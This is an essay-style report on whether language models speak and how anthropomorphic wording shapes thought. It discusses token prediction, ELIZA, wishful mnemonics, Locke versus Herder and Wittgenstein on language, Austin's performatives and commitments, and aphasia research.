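# Anthropomorphising language models: whether they speak, and what describing them as speakers does

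## What the worry is and how a language model produces text

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, such as beliefs, feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. People often anthropomorphise language models. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on numerical settings tuned on data. Developers train it to predict the next piece of a text, and usually train it further to work as an assistant. ChatGPT is the best-known such assistant. Because the output is ordinary prose, people describe the model with the verbs they use for one another.

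Suppose someone types to a language model that her basil is wilting although she waters it every day, and asks what is wrong. The reply is that the basil is probably getting too much water, followed by a question about how wet the soil is. A researcher would report that the model understood the question, thinks the plant has had too much water, isn't certain, and asked for more information. Few readers would find this wording odd, and it is common enough in research papers that people have begun to count it. But "asked" ordinarily implies somebody who wants to know. The verbs present the model as a communicative agent, something that says things to others, means them, and can be held to them.

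Critics of this way of talking make three claims, often together. The claim of misdescription is that a language model is not a communicative agent, so verbs like "ask" and "think" are false of it. Testing this claim requires a philosophical account of what asking or thinking requires, and then facts about the models, some of which experiments can supply.

The claim of unnoticed influence is that people who write and read "the model thinks" come to believe things about the system that they would not otherwise have believed, without noticing the wording's effect. Even many papers that use mental verbs can't establish this, since their authors may have held the view first and chosen the verbs to suit it. Establishing it requires comparing similar readers who get different wordings and checking what they noticed.

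The broadest claim is that language configures the world, meaning that the words used to describe language models help determine what companies build, what regulators regulate and how people treat the machines. Evidence for this claim must come largely from outside the laboratory and show how the words led to these outcomes.

Either claim can be true without the other. "The sun rises" misdescribes the solar system but doesn't mislead astronomers. An accurate term might still draw attention to one feature of a system and away from another. Someone could also accept the misdescription claim while holding the everyday view of language, on which thoughts come first and words merely express them. On that view, a researcher who writes "thinks" knows what she means by it.

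### From tokens to a reply

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give a compact account of the machinery. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and refines those numbers layer by layer, mixing in information from other tokens according to their relevance. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", this is how the numbers for "it" can come to reflect "class". At the end the network computes, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next given everything so far:

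P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

Another program picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. It repeats these steps until the reply is complete.

Suppose the reply about the basil so far reads "Your basil is probably getting too much". The probabilities below are invented, and for simplicity any token not listed has a probability of zero.

| Next token | Invented probability | After sharpening |
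|---|---|---|
| water | 0.70 | 0.907 |
| sun | 0.20 | 0.074 |
| fertiliser | 0.10 | 0.019 |

The simplest procedure always takes the most probable token. Assistants commonly sample instead. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and prints "water" if the number is below 0.70, "sun" if it is between 0.70 and 0.90, and "fertiliser" if it is higher. A draw of 0.83 gives "sun". That word is now part of the text, so the text is more likely to continue with advice about moving the pot into the shade.

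The last column shows the effect of a setting called temperature. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. With T = 0.5, it squares them, giving 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01, and divides each by their total of 0.54. "Sun" now appears in about 7 runs out of 100 instead of 20, although the network has not changed. A researcher who saw one run would report that the model thinks the plant is too wet, and a researcher who saw another would report that it thinks the plant is scorched. Nor should 0.70 be read as the model's confidence in overwatering, because it is the probability of a particular word at that point in the text, which depends on the phrasing as well as the diagnosis. A single reply is therefore poor evidence of what the network believes, though none of this shows that it has no beliefs.

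The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers run the network over a corpus that often holds trillions of words from websites, books and code. An algorithm slightly adjusts the network's weights, its internal numerical settings, to give higher probability to the tokens that actually came next. The resulting base model is good at continuing text but not at following instructions. Given the basil question, it might well produce three more questions, as if continuing a page from a gardening forum. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training. They train it further on curated examples of prompts and good responses, then use human rankings of its outputs to make helpful, honest and harmless ones more likely.

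During post-training, the model learns the format of a conversation. A chat is stored as one long text. Software puts markers around each message to show whose turn it is, adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and passes the text to the network, which continues it. When the network generates a marker for the end of the turn, the software stops the loop and displays the new text as a reply. Without that stop, the network could go on to write the user's next message too, which is one reason some researchers treat the assistant as a character that the network produces.

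Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a language model is "just" predicting tokens. They find two mistakes in it. First, post-training optimises the network for more than prediction. Second, the objective that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does. A network might get better at predicting the next token in worked arithmetic by learning to do arithmetic, and finding out whether a given network does so requires examining it.

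Like mental vocabulary, the term "text generator" describes only part of what these systems do in 2026. Developers now connect assistants to tools. The model generates a command in an agreed format, and the surrounding software runs the command, adds the result to the text, and runs the model again. Assistants can continue like this for hours without human input, searching, editing files and running programs. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) use the term "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue goals people have specified, with some autonomy. The term leaves open whether the system has human-like intentions. If such a system deleted someone's files, telling them that it had generated text would explain little.

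### ELIZA and its users

People saw minds behind computer-generated text long before neural networks could produce it. In January 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published a description of a program that held typed conversations in English. Weizenbaum (1966) wrote in *ELIZA* that he wanted to explain the program so plainly that its magic would crumble away, and the mechanism is simple enough to follow by hand.

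The program scans the user's sentence for keywords, some of which outrank others. In "I know everybody laughed at me", the word "everybody" outranks "I", because Weizenbaum judged that people who talk in universals usually have somebody specific in mind, so the program replies "Who in particular are you thinking of". Each keyword comes with templates for splitting the sentence and rules for building a reply. For "It seems that you hate me" the template is (0 YOU 0 ME), where 0 stands for any number of words. It splits the sentence into four parts, and the rule (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU) inserts the third part, "hate", into a stock phrase without using its meaning. Any sentence of the form "I am BLAH", as Weizenbaum put it, can become "How long have you been BLAH".

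If the program found no keyword, it printed either a filler such as "Please go on" or a reply based on something the user had said earlier. To make such replies possible, it stored a reworked copy of any sentence in which "my" was the top keyword. In the published sample conversation, the user says near the start that a boyfriend insisted on the visit. Much later the user types "Bullies", and the program asks whether that has anything to do with the boyfriend having made the user come. The question reads like a therapist's insight, but the program had no rule for "bullies" and was reusing the stored sentence. The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried contained about 50 keywords.

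Weizenbaum reported that some subjects were "very hard to convince that ELIZA (with its present script) is not human". This is an anecdote from the program's author, who gave no numbers and described no procedure. His explanation, which has held up better than the evidence, is that the script imitated a psychotherapist, and a therapist may feign ignorance. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has a purpose and credits the therapist with knowledge and insight. These assumptions all come from the patient. Weizenbaum added that the impression of being understood may be illusory between people too.

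This is the ELIZA effect, in which users read more understanding, empathy or intelligence into a program than its mechanisms justify. The story has grown with retelling, and IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* takes its title from one of the best-known episodes. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) argues that Weizenbaum intended the program as a platform for research into how people interpret and misinterpret in conversation, not as a chatbot, and that its fame obscured this purpose. The original code was missing for more than fifty years. Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) report in *ELIZA Reanimated* that they found a printout in Weizenbaum's archive and got it running on an emulated IBM 7094, so anyone with a suitable computer can now try the program that impressed those subjects.

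The ELIZA episode shows that fluent, apt replies can convince people of an understanding that isn't there, but not that understanding is absent whenever replies are fluent. Weizenbaum could show that his program didn't understand by pointing to its rules, but nobody can yet read a large network's workings that way. He also proposed a stricter test of understanding than keeping a conversation going, which was to draw valid conclusions from what one has been told. ELIZA failed because it discarded nearly all its input. A language model keeps the conversation in its input, so it doesn't fail for that reason. The philosophers Cappelen and Dever argue that the impression of a speaker fades quickly with ELIZA but survives long exchanges with language models. Freire and colleagues reply that better performance might simply strengthen the ELIZA effect, and that an impression isn't justified just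 because it persists. They are right about that, but their reply leaves open what would justify it.

### Wishful mnemonics

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about researchers who, unlike ELIZA's subjects, had written the programs they fooled themselves about. In a passage quoted by Mitchell (2021) in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, he says that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND is "merely begging the question" and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". He suggested calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still be persuaded that it implements some part of understanding. He called names like UNDERSTAND wishful mnemonics, meaning labels for the ability one hopes a piece of code has. Ireson-Paine's summary of McDermott's paper, also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, notes that McDermott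 pleaded guilty to the same faults.

Read the Sequences' *Truly Part of You* reproduces a second example of the test. Programs of the period stored knowledge as labelled nodes, with HAPPINESS joined to STATE-OF-MIND by a link called IS-A. Renaming STATE-OF-MIND as G1073 doesn't change how the program runs, but the program no longer looks as if it contains a fact about happiness, because the English reader had been supplying that fact.

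A trained network passes this renaming test trivially, since its weights are numbers that nobody named. The suggestive labels are now attached to the system's behaviours, settings and tests. Mitchell uses benchmarks as an example. Researchers named one test set the Stanford Question Answering Dataset and another after reading comprehension. After programs beat the human scores on them, headlines appeared such as "Computers are getting better than humans at reading". The tests covered only narrow versions of those skills, and many let programs score well through statistical shortcuts. Mitchell argues that such terms can unconsciously shape even experts' thinking, in reply to the defence that experts use them as harmless shorthand. The headlines suggest that the names influence the public, though nobody reported the same results under a duller name for comparison. As evidence about experts,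 she quotes remarks such as a lead researcher's that the Go-playing program AlphaGo "thought it would win", but a quotation cannot show whether the words formed the belief or only expressed it.

The blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) adds a bolder version from Phil Agre, who wrote about AI research as an insider in the 1990s. According to Agre, the field's practical aim was to build systems "whose operation can be narrated using intentional vocabulary", words like planning, reasoning and choosing. He denied that this was conscious deception, but he thought it left designers unable to conceive of alternatives to their usual techniques. If he was right, the vocabulary shaped the machines as well as people's opinions of them, which is a small instance of the configuring claim.

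LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, extend the complaint to language models. They mainly argue that terms like "reasoning" and "hallucination" have a narrow technical sense and a rich everyday one, so a speaker can benefit from the rich sense and fall back on the narrow one when challenged. One of their cases is the paper that popularised "chain of thought", the practice of having a model write out intermediate steps before its answer. The paper's title states that the method elicits reasoning, though its text leaves open whether the network is "actually" reasoning. Some recent models have a setting called "enable thinking", the kind of name McDermott criticised, which makes the output longer and more elaborate. LaCroix and colleagues also argue that this vocabulary encourages investment and influences policy, but that causal claim needs more support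 than an analysis of terms can give.

### Whose anthropomorphism, and is it a mistake?

The woman with the basil may feel that the assistant is concerned for her plant. This is anthropomorphism by a user, and ELIZA is the classic case. A researcher who writes that the model "believes" the soil is wet is anthropomorphising as a theorist, which was McDermott's subject. A company that gives an assistant a name, a voice, a first-person "I" and a sympathetic manner is supplying human-like cues, whatever anyone goes on to believe. Freire and colleagues call this anthropomorphic design and distinguish it from anthropomorphism proper. The distinction matters for remedies, because removing every mental verb from research papers would not stop the assistant from printing "I think".

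Freire and colleagues point out that in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb "says" presents ChatGPT as an agent. They suggest that this grammar may encourage readers to picture an intentional speaker, though it may only strengthen that tendency rather than cause it.

This report follows Freire and colleagues in using "anthropomorphism" to mean treating a system as if it had human-like properties "whether or not such capacities are warranted". On this definition, anthropomorphism isn't necessarily an error. LaCroix and colleagues define it as the "projection" of human attributes onto nonhuman things, which sounds like a mistake before anyone has looked at the thing. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", took nearly the opposite view in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He held that ascribing beliefs, intentions and wants to a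 machine is sometimes correct, if done conservatively, and sometimes necessary to express what one knows about its state. He may have been wrong, but a definition can't show that. A critic who defines anthropomorphism as an error assumes what needs to be shown, much as the programmer did who named his loop UNDERSTAND.

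## Is language a tool for expressing thought, or does it form thought?

A researcher who writes that a model "thinks" the soil is wet can defend the verb by saying that she knows what she means. This defence relies on the instrumental view of language, on which thought comes first and words only convey it to other people. A badly chosen verb is then a labelling mistake, which she can correct by saying more exactly what she had in mind. On the constitutive view, language partly makes the thoughts, relationships and social facts that people use it to talk about, so the verb may have helped shape what she had in mind.

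### Words as signs of thoughts

Histories of the instrumental view usually begin with Aristotle, in the fourth century BC. He wrote in *On Interpretation* that "spoken words are the symbols of mental experience" and that written words are symbols of spoken ones. He added that speech and writing differ between peoples, but the experiences they symbolise are the same for everyone, as are the things those experiences are images of. On this view, a Greek and a Persian who see the same horse have the same experience of it but use different words for it.

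It is uncertain how much theory to read into these sentences. Walz (2006) complains in *The Opening of On Interpretation* that readers have lacked a literal enough translation of them. In *Non-Human Words*, the humanities scholar Tobias Rees (2022) argues that for Aristotle language reflected a divine reason that also ordered the world, and that the idea of language as a human tool for naming things came only in the seventeenth century.

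The view that language is a tool for expressing thought was explicit by 1651, when the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Of Speech*, the fourth chapter of *Leviathan*, that the general use of speech is to turn "the train of our thoughts, into a train of words". The words help the thinker remember her thoughts and let other people know what she thinks, wants or fears.

John Locke, in *Of Words* (1690), the third book of his *Essay concerning Human Understanding*, stated most fully the view that language is a tool for expressing thought. A person's thoughts are hidden from others, so people chose sounds to mark them. Words "stand for nothing but the ideas in the mind of him that uses them". Parrots can make the sounds but have no language, because they have no ideas for the sounds to mark. Locke thought that people often talk like parrots too, since children learn many words before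 they have the ideas. By Locke's test, a language model speaks only if it has something that functions as an idea.

Locke's account also explains how a verb like "thinks" could mislead. He imagines a child who has noticed only that gold is shiny and yellow, and who therefore calls the same colour in a peacock's tail gold. Someone who knows that gold is heavy and melts uses the same word for a richer idea. Each assumes that the other means the same thing, and people seldom check. An engineer may likewise write "thinks" for the intermediate text a model produces before its answer, while a newspaper reader takes it to mean that somebody is considering the question. The engineer's statement is true in her sense of the word, but the reader forms a false belief from it, and neither notices.

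The instrumental view, that language is a tool for expressing thought, doesn't imply that wording is harmless. Hobbes compared a person who forgets what his words stand for to a bird in lime twigs, which gets more stuck the more it struggles. In his chapter on the abuse of words, which Jack Lynch includes in *Selections from An Essay concerning Human Understanding*, Locke likens people who shift a word's meaning during an argument to a merchant who counts an 8 as seven or nine, whichever suits him. LaCroix and colleagues make much the same complaint about the word "reasoning". A critic can therefore accept that words influence thought unnoticed and still hold the instrumental view. Hobbes's remedy is to settle definitions before reasoning, as geometers do. People who think language is a tool and people who think it forms thought disagree about how much this remedy can help.

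Locke also noticed that our verbs for thinking, such as "apprehend", "comprehend" and "conceive", began as words for things people could see or touch, and that speakers later applied them to operations of the mind. By this account, extending "understand" from people to machines is ordinary. It works if the speaker has an idea of the new thing and her hearers can learn which idea it is.

### Words as part of the thought

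Most recent writers use a contrast drawn by the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor. *The Language Animal* (2016) sets Hobbes, Locke and the French philosopher Condillac against three German writers, Hamann, Herder and Humboldt. Taylor calls the first group's theories designative and "enframing", which, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains, means that they fit language into a picture of human life that could have been drawn without it. According to the psychoanalytic writers Stolorow and Atwood, the difference is one of timing. On the designative view, an idea is fully formed before anyone names it, while on the Germans' constitutive view, language transforms what it names. Taylor sides with the Germans, and Prospect's *How words shape our world* quotes his basic thesis that we can understand language only through "its constitutive role in human life".

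Johann Gottfried Herder made the founding argument in his 1772 prize essay on the origin of language. Condillac had imagined two children alone in a desert who gradually turn their natural cries into signs. Herder objected that Condillac had assumed what he needed to explain. A cry of fear can frighten a child who understands nothing about signs. But to treat the cry as standing for danger, the child must already understand that one thing can stand for another, which is most of what it takes to have a language.

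Herder gives the example of a person who meets a sheep. A wolf sees food, but the person can attend to the animal without wanting anything from it, pick out its bleating as a distinguishing mark, and recognise it next time as the one that bleats. For Herder this mark is already a word, even if nobody says it aloud. Locke could reply that a silent mark in the mind is what he calls an idea. They would still disagree about whether a person could have such marks before acquiring language.

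Wilhelm von Humboldt, a linguist and Prussian statesman, described language as the formative organ of thought, and as an activity rather than a finished product. He also held that each language carries a view of the world, a claim psychologists have since tested on speakers of different languages. In the twentieth century Martin Heidegger went further and wrote that language itself speaks, while people speak by responding to it. In plainer terms, nobody chooses a vocabulary from scratch. A child grows up among people who already talk of weeds, neighbours and debts, and she learns to see things in those categories before she can question them.

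Ludwig Wittgenstein made a different argument against the instrumental view. His *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) opens with Augustine's recollection of learning to talk by noticing which sound adults made for which thing. Wittgenstein then describes a builder who calls out "slab" and an assistant who brings him one. The assistant knows the word because he knows what to do when he hears it, whether or not he pictures a slab. Wittgenstein called such a pattern of words and activities a language game, and proposed that for a large class of cases the meaning of a word is its use in the language.

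In his best-known argument against private meanings, Wittgenstein supposes that everyone has a box with something in it that they call a "beetle", and nobody can look into anyone else's box. The boxes might contain different things, or some might be empty, and people could still talk about beetles exactly as before. So what is in the box plays no part in what the word means in their common language. If Locke's ideas are hidden inside each person in the same way, they can't give public words their meaning.

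This is a serious problem for Locke, although he had noticed part of it. He wrote that common use ties sounds to ideas by tacit consent, and that a speaker who ignores common use doesn't speak properly. A modern defender can also give up the claim that thoughts are private. She can say that thoughts show in what people do, so others can check them, but that they still come before words, and the beetle example doesn't refute this view. Wittgenstein himself compared words to the tools in a toolbox. He objected to the assumption that all words do the same job, supposedly naming something, when their uses differ like those of a hammer, glue and a ruler.

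### What comes before the words

The best argument for the instrumental view starts from the common experience of trying a word, stopping, and saying that it isn't what you meant. A speaker can reject the word only by comparing it with something, so she must have had something in mind before she found the words for it.

An essay in The Hedgehog Review, an American journal of cultural criticism, draws the opposite lesson from this experience. In a hard conversation, say with a friend whose marriage is ending, a speaker's thoughts are half-formed, and finding the right words makes them definite enough for her to truly have them. But the essay also grants that the half-formed thought is definite enough for her to recognise the right words when they come. This rules out the extreme claim that there is no thought without words, but it is compatible with the more modest claim that what she had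 at the start wasn't yet the thought she ended up with.

The constitutive view better accounts for thoughts that nobody seems able to have without symbols, and Hobbes gives examples. Someone who could never learn the number words may nod at every stroke of the clock and say "one, one, one", but he can never know what hour it strikes. A man without speech might study a triangle and find that its angles equal two right angles, but he would have to begin again with a triangle of another shape. A man with the word "triangle" can see that the result depended only on the features that made him call the figure a triangle, and conclude that it holds for every triangle. Hobbes also held that truth and falsity belong to speech and not to things, and that without speech there would be no contract, society or peace. Although he is a stock example of an instrumental theorist, in these passages he gives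 words a much larger role than expressing finished thoughts.

A defender of the tool view can reply that a tool which makes new work possible is still a tool. An astronomer can see moons through a telescope that she couldn't see without it, but the telescope doesn't make the moons. This reply works for the clock, which strikes five whether or not anyone can count. It fails for contracts, since no contract existed for the word to reveal. The answer may differ from case to case, and the constitutive view is strongest where people make something by speaking.

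### What a promise makes

J. L. Austin, an Oxford philosopher, studied such cases in lectures published as *How to Do Things with Words* (1962). A person who says "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow" is making a bet, not reporting one. Austin called such utterances performatives. They aren't true or false, but they can go wrong, and he classified the ways they do. If there is no accepted procedure, or the wrong person carries it out, the act misfires and isn't performed. A passer-by who breaks a bottle against a ship and shouts a name, for example, hasn't named the ship. If the speaker is insincere, as when someone promises with no intention of keeping his word, the act is an abuse of the procedure but still takes effect.

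Suppose the woman with the basil is going away and asks her neighbour to water it on Friday. He answers, "I promise I will." Perhaps he had been meaning to do it anyway. These things exist after he has spoken that did not exist before:

- He owes her the watering.
- She can release him from it, and he can't release himself by changing his mind.
- A dry pot on Friday evening can be a broken promise, where earlier it could only have been bad luck for the basil.
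- If he forgets, she is entitled to an explanation, and probably an apology.

She may also stop looking for someone else to do it, but the soil is as wet as before. Austin would have left this change in her behaviour off the list, because he distinguished what a speaker does in saying something from the further effects of saying it.

The neighbour's promise did more than make known his "wills and purposes", which Hobbes lists among the uses of speech. If he had only told her, truthfully, that he was planning to water the plant and then changed his mind, he might have been inconsiderate, but he wouldn't have broken a promise. And if he was lying when he promised, he had no such purpose to make known, yet he still owes her the watering. A defender of the instrumental view can answer that promising is a practice made up of people's expectations of each other, and that the words are only the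 agreed signal, which explains why a nod would have done as well. But that signal changes what one person owes another, which is not the function Aristotle and Locke gave to words.

Austin eventually came to doubt that performatives are a separate class. Stating something is also an act, and it makes the speaker answerable for what she says. A gardener who says that the basil is getting too much water can be asked how she knows, and is at fault if she made it up. So the question about promises also applies to plain answers, which are most of what an assistant produces.

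Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores brought this line of thought to computing in *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986). Winograd had written one of the most admired language programs of the early 1970s, which answered questions about toy blocks. Drawing on Heidegger and on Austin's successors, Winograd and Flores argued that the point of language is less to describe the world than to create commitments. They analysed office work as "conversations for action" with a fixed set of moves. One person makes a request, and the other promises, declines, or offers something else. If he promises, he later reports that the job is done, and the conversation ends only when the person who asked declares that she is satisfied. In the basil example, the neighbour texts that he has watered the basil, and she either thanks him or points out that he watered the mint instead.

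Winograd and Flores concluded that a computer can convey people's commitments but can't make its own. When a program appears to answer a question, it passes on the commitments of the people who built it, and saying that the program understands hides their role. Winograd and Flores held that only somebody whom others can hold responsible can make a commitment, and that a program doesn't become such a somebody by getting better at producing sentences. Their reasoning didn't depend on the fact that the programs they knew followed hand-written rules.

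### The two views applied to language models

A 2024 essay in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM makes a similar case against language models. It treats requests and promises as events in a relationship. One person asks for something that is missing, another promises to provide it, and their trust grows or fails depending on what happens next. The essay grants that a model might track a conversation, record what people agreed and send the record to those responsible. But it argues that a model has no concerns of its own, so a broken promise doesn't matter to it. The essay cites as evidence that when a model causes damage, we hold its designers responsible, not the machine.

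The essay also contrasts predicting the words of a commitment with making one, but this contrast is weak. A groom who repeats his vows after the registrar gets married by reproducing somebody else's words. As Millière and Buckner point out, a network's training objective also doesn't determine everything the network does. The argument from blame is better, but it describes our present practice, and on the constitutive view practice makes commitments possible. A company has no feelings but can sign a contract because the law provides for it. The essay's defenders could reply that a company signs through people who do have concerns. That seems right, and it means that communities can create new kinds of promiser, but it leaves open whether they could create one with no people behind it. The essay is inconsistent on this, saying in one paragraph that models cannot take part in promising "yet"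 and in the next that they cannot make any commitments at all.

Suppose the assistant had replied, "I'll remind you on Friday." With access to a calendar, it might well do so, and she might rely on it. If no reminder came, she could have a complaint against the company. The two sides dispute whether the assistant owed her anything.

The Hedgehog Review essay starts from the idea of a half-formed thought and reaches the same verdict as Communications of the ACM. It argues that models have no vague ideas for words to bring into focus and nothing of their own to say, and that they find each word by predicting what people would most likely say. The essay states this conclusion more than it argues for it. One can investigate whether a network holds anything half-formed before it produces a word, since that is a question about how the network works.

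The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh and the communication scholar David Gunkel reject the terms of the debate about ChatGPT. In *ChatGPT: deconstructing the debate and moving it forward* (2023), they observe that people who dismiss the system and people who marvel at it both distinguish what it appears to do from what it really does, and then argue about the second. They trace this distinction to Plato and, through the French philosopher Jacques Derrida, connect it with Aristotle's ordering of thought, speech and writing. Derrida called this way of thinking logocentrism. On this view, we trust a text because a living speaker who knows what he is talking about stands behind it. Critics who call a model's text a mere semblance of language because nothing behind it understands rely on the same view.

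They offer instead an account of meaning that needs no speaker. The linguist Ferdinand de Saussure held that a sign gets its meaning from its differences from other signs, as a dictionary illustrates by defining words only with other words. The literary critic Roland Barthes located the meaning of a text in its reader. On this account, a model's output is simply text that people and machines produce together and readers make sense of. In *Does Writing have a Future?*, Gunkel agrees with the critics that ChatGPT doesn't truly understand language, and denies only that its writing is therefore meaningless.

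On that narrow point he is surely right. Anyone who calls the advice about the basil meaningless has to explain how its reader managed to follow it. But the misdescription claim was about whether the model says things and means them, and meaning supplied by readers doesn't bear on that. ELIZA's users supplied plenty of meaning, and Weizenbaum could tell them what they had got wrong because he distinguished how his program appeared from how it worked. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel want to drop that distinction, but they seem to need it too. They ask researchers to find out whose labour keeps ChatGPT running and who decides what it may print, which are questions about what lies behind the appearance.

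The dictionary is also doubtful support for the idea that words get their meaning from other words. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel quote the observation that a person who knows no words can't learn any from a dictionary, which suggests that the first words must get their meaning from something else.

They do answer two objections. The first is that their view is relativist, and they reply that people can work out standards of truth and meaning together without an absolute foundation. The second is that it is useless in practice. They reply that giving up the question "Is this real?" makes room for questions about who holds power over these systems and whom the systems exclude. Those questions matter, but it isn't clear why anyone must stop asking whether something is real to ask them. Someone deciding whether to trust a diagnosis of her plant, for example, still has reason to ask what produced it.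 The two have since written a book-length introduction to language models, *Communicative AI* (2025).

Other writers go further and credit the models with language. Rees argues that words stopped being exclusive to humans with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Critics insist that real words need a human subject who gives them meaning, and he replies that this conception of language arose only in the last few centuries. His history may be right, but it doesn't refute the critics, since a recent idea can be true. In *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, Denson reports a different argument. The media theorist M. Beatrice Fazi holds that models produce genuine language because they unify many separate elements into a structured whole, much as Kant thought the mind does with experience. Her account doesn't require models to intend to communicate or to have contact with anything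 outside the text.

Some people who think machines can speak also hold the instrumental view. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel recall Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tested a system called LaMDA in 2022. LaMDA produced statements that it was sentient and wanted to be recognised as a person, and Lemoine took them as signs that it was sentient or nearly so. He treated its words as Locke treats a person's, as outward signs of what is in the mind. His inference was poor because a model trained on human writing could produce such sentences without being sentient, but someone with better evidence of inner states could make a good argument of the same kind.

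| | Argument that models speak | Argument that they don't |
|---|---|---|
| **Instrumental view** | The network has states that do the work of ideas, and its words express them. Lemoine argued in this way from LaMDA's replies. | Nothing in the network does the work of an idea, so it is in the position of Locke's parrots. |
| **Constitutive view** | Words get their meaning from a language and from shared practices, with no finished thought behind them, and models now take part in both. Rees and Fazi defend versions of the point about language. | Speaking means taking on commitments among people with shared concerns, which models can't do. The essay in Communications of the ACM argues this. |

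Rees and Fazi share Herder's denial that a finished thought must come before the words, but not the interest in human life that Taylor finds in him. Even so, all four boxes are filled. A reader who accepts the instrumental view still has to find out whether a network has anything like ideas, and one who accepts the constitutive view has to find out whether a model can have a place in the practice of answering for what one says.

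### Three readings of "configures our world"

Coeckelbergh and Gunkel write that language "shapes our thinking and configures our world". They cite a good deal of philosophy in support but give no separate argument. The phrase could mean that words affect what people notice, that words create social facts such as promises, or that words affect what people build. Each claim needs different support, but a reader persuaded by the example of promises may think she has accepted all three.

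The reading about social facts needs no experiment, because the neighbour's promise is enough to establish it, as are contracts, bets and the names of ships. But words create social facts only when Austin's conditions are met. Like the passer-by with the bottle, a researcher can't make a model a speaker by calling it one, because no accepted procedure lets her do so. A parliament could make an AI system a legal person by passing a law. The system would then have new legal duties, but the law would not give it any thoughts.

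Words plausibly affect what people notice. Somebody who has the word "overwatering" has a reason to feel the soil, where another person sees only yellow leaves. Only studies of people can settle how large such effects are and whether people can overcome them. The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave a reason to doubt the most extreme version of the idea, on which speakers of different languages live in different worlds. He argued that we can recognise behaviour as language only if we can translate much of it, and that we can translate it only if we share many beliefs with its speakers about the same things. We would therefore have no reason to call something a language if it were cut off from our world. Denson uses this argument against Fazi, who suggests that a model has a self-contained world of its own, and concludes that a model's words, if they mean anything, are about the same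 world everybody else talks about.

The claim that words affect what people build is causal, and argument alone can show only that such an effect is possible. Winograd and Flores provide an example. In the 1980s a company that Flores had helped to found sold an email program called the Coordinator, which put their theory of language into software. It asked senders to mark a message as a request, an offer or a promise, and kept track of the commitments still open. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman later objected that such categories serve to discipline the people who have to work with them. The theory had become part of its users' working day, but the designers had put it into the program deliberately. Agre suggested that intentional vocabulary guided the design of AI systems without anyone intending deception. This is harder to show, because funding, data and hardware might have led to the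 same machines under plainer names.

People can also be changed by the descriptions they read of themselves. The Hedgehog Review essay quotes the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, who wrote that man "makes pictures of himself and then comes to resemble the picture". Its example is a December 2022 post in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that he and his readers were stochastic parrots, a phrase critics use for language models. The essay raises the worry that people who believed this would stop trying to say anything better than the most likely thing. That could happen, though the essay doesn't name anyone who has stopped trying.

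## What studies of people show about language and thought

A stroke can destroy most of a person's language and still leave her able to do arithmetic. Such patients matter to the dispute between Locke and Herder because they show whether people can think after losing their words. Psychologists have also tested whether words affect what people see or decide, by giving the same task to speakers of different languages or by changing a word in a text and comparing readers' responses. The claim that words influence people without their noticing depends mostly on these studies, though the patients get more attention.

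### Reasoning with severe aphasia

Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, argue that people use language mainly to share their thoughts and don't need it to think. The article is a review of many studies, and its most direct evidence comes from people with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. Some of these patients had lost both words and grammar, and researchers made sure that the problem was with language itself, not with hearing or moving the mouth. These patients could still solve mathematical problems, reason about causes, work out what another person believed and find their way around.

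The number of patients matters less here than in a survey. If a kind of thinking requires language, nobody without language can do it, so one patient who clearly can is enough to refute the claim. Other patients lose some of their reasoning along with their language, but this may be because the damage also reached neighbouring parts of the brain.

Researchers study people with intact language using functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. They first locate each volunteer's language areas by comparing her brain activity while she reads or hears sentences with her activity during a similar task without language. These areas respond most to sentences, less to lists of unconnected words and least to invented words, so they seem to process both meaning and grammar. The language areas stay largely inactive while she does arithmetic, solves logic problems, reads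 computer code or thinks about what somebody else believes, and other areas become active. This is evidence against the idea that such thinking is silent speech.

People can also have near-typical language when their reasoning is impaired. According to Fedorenko and colleagues, this is true of people with Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder that involves intellectual disability. So even in people, fluent sentences are an unreliable sign of good reasoning.

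The article's other argument is that languages look well designed for communication. In "Alfred said that Zoe gave pizza to monkeys who wanted bananas", the distances between grammatically linked words, such as "gave" and "pizza", add up to 13. If English put verbs after their objects but kept prepositions before their nouns, a rare combination among the world's languages, the total would be 22. Shorter distances make sentences easier to produce and understand. This is weaker evidence than the evidence from patients, because a system that suits communication may also be used for thought, and Fedorenko and colleagues concede that some of the features they cite have other possible explanations.

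Watumull replies in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool* that language creates thoughts and that people use it mainly to communicate with themselves. He argues from linguistic theory and the philosophy of art. But anyone who holds this view has to explain where the patients' thoughts come from.

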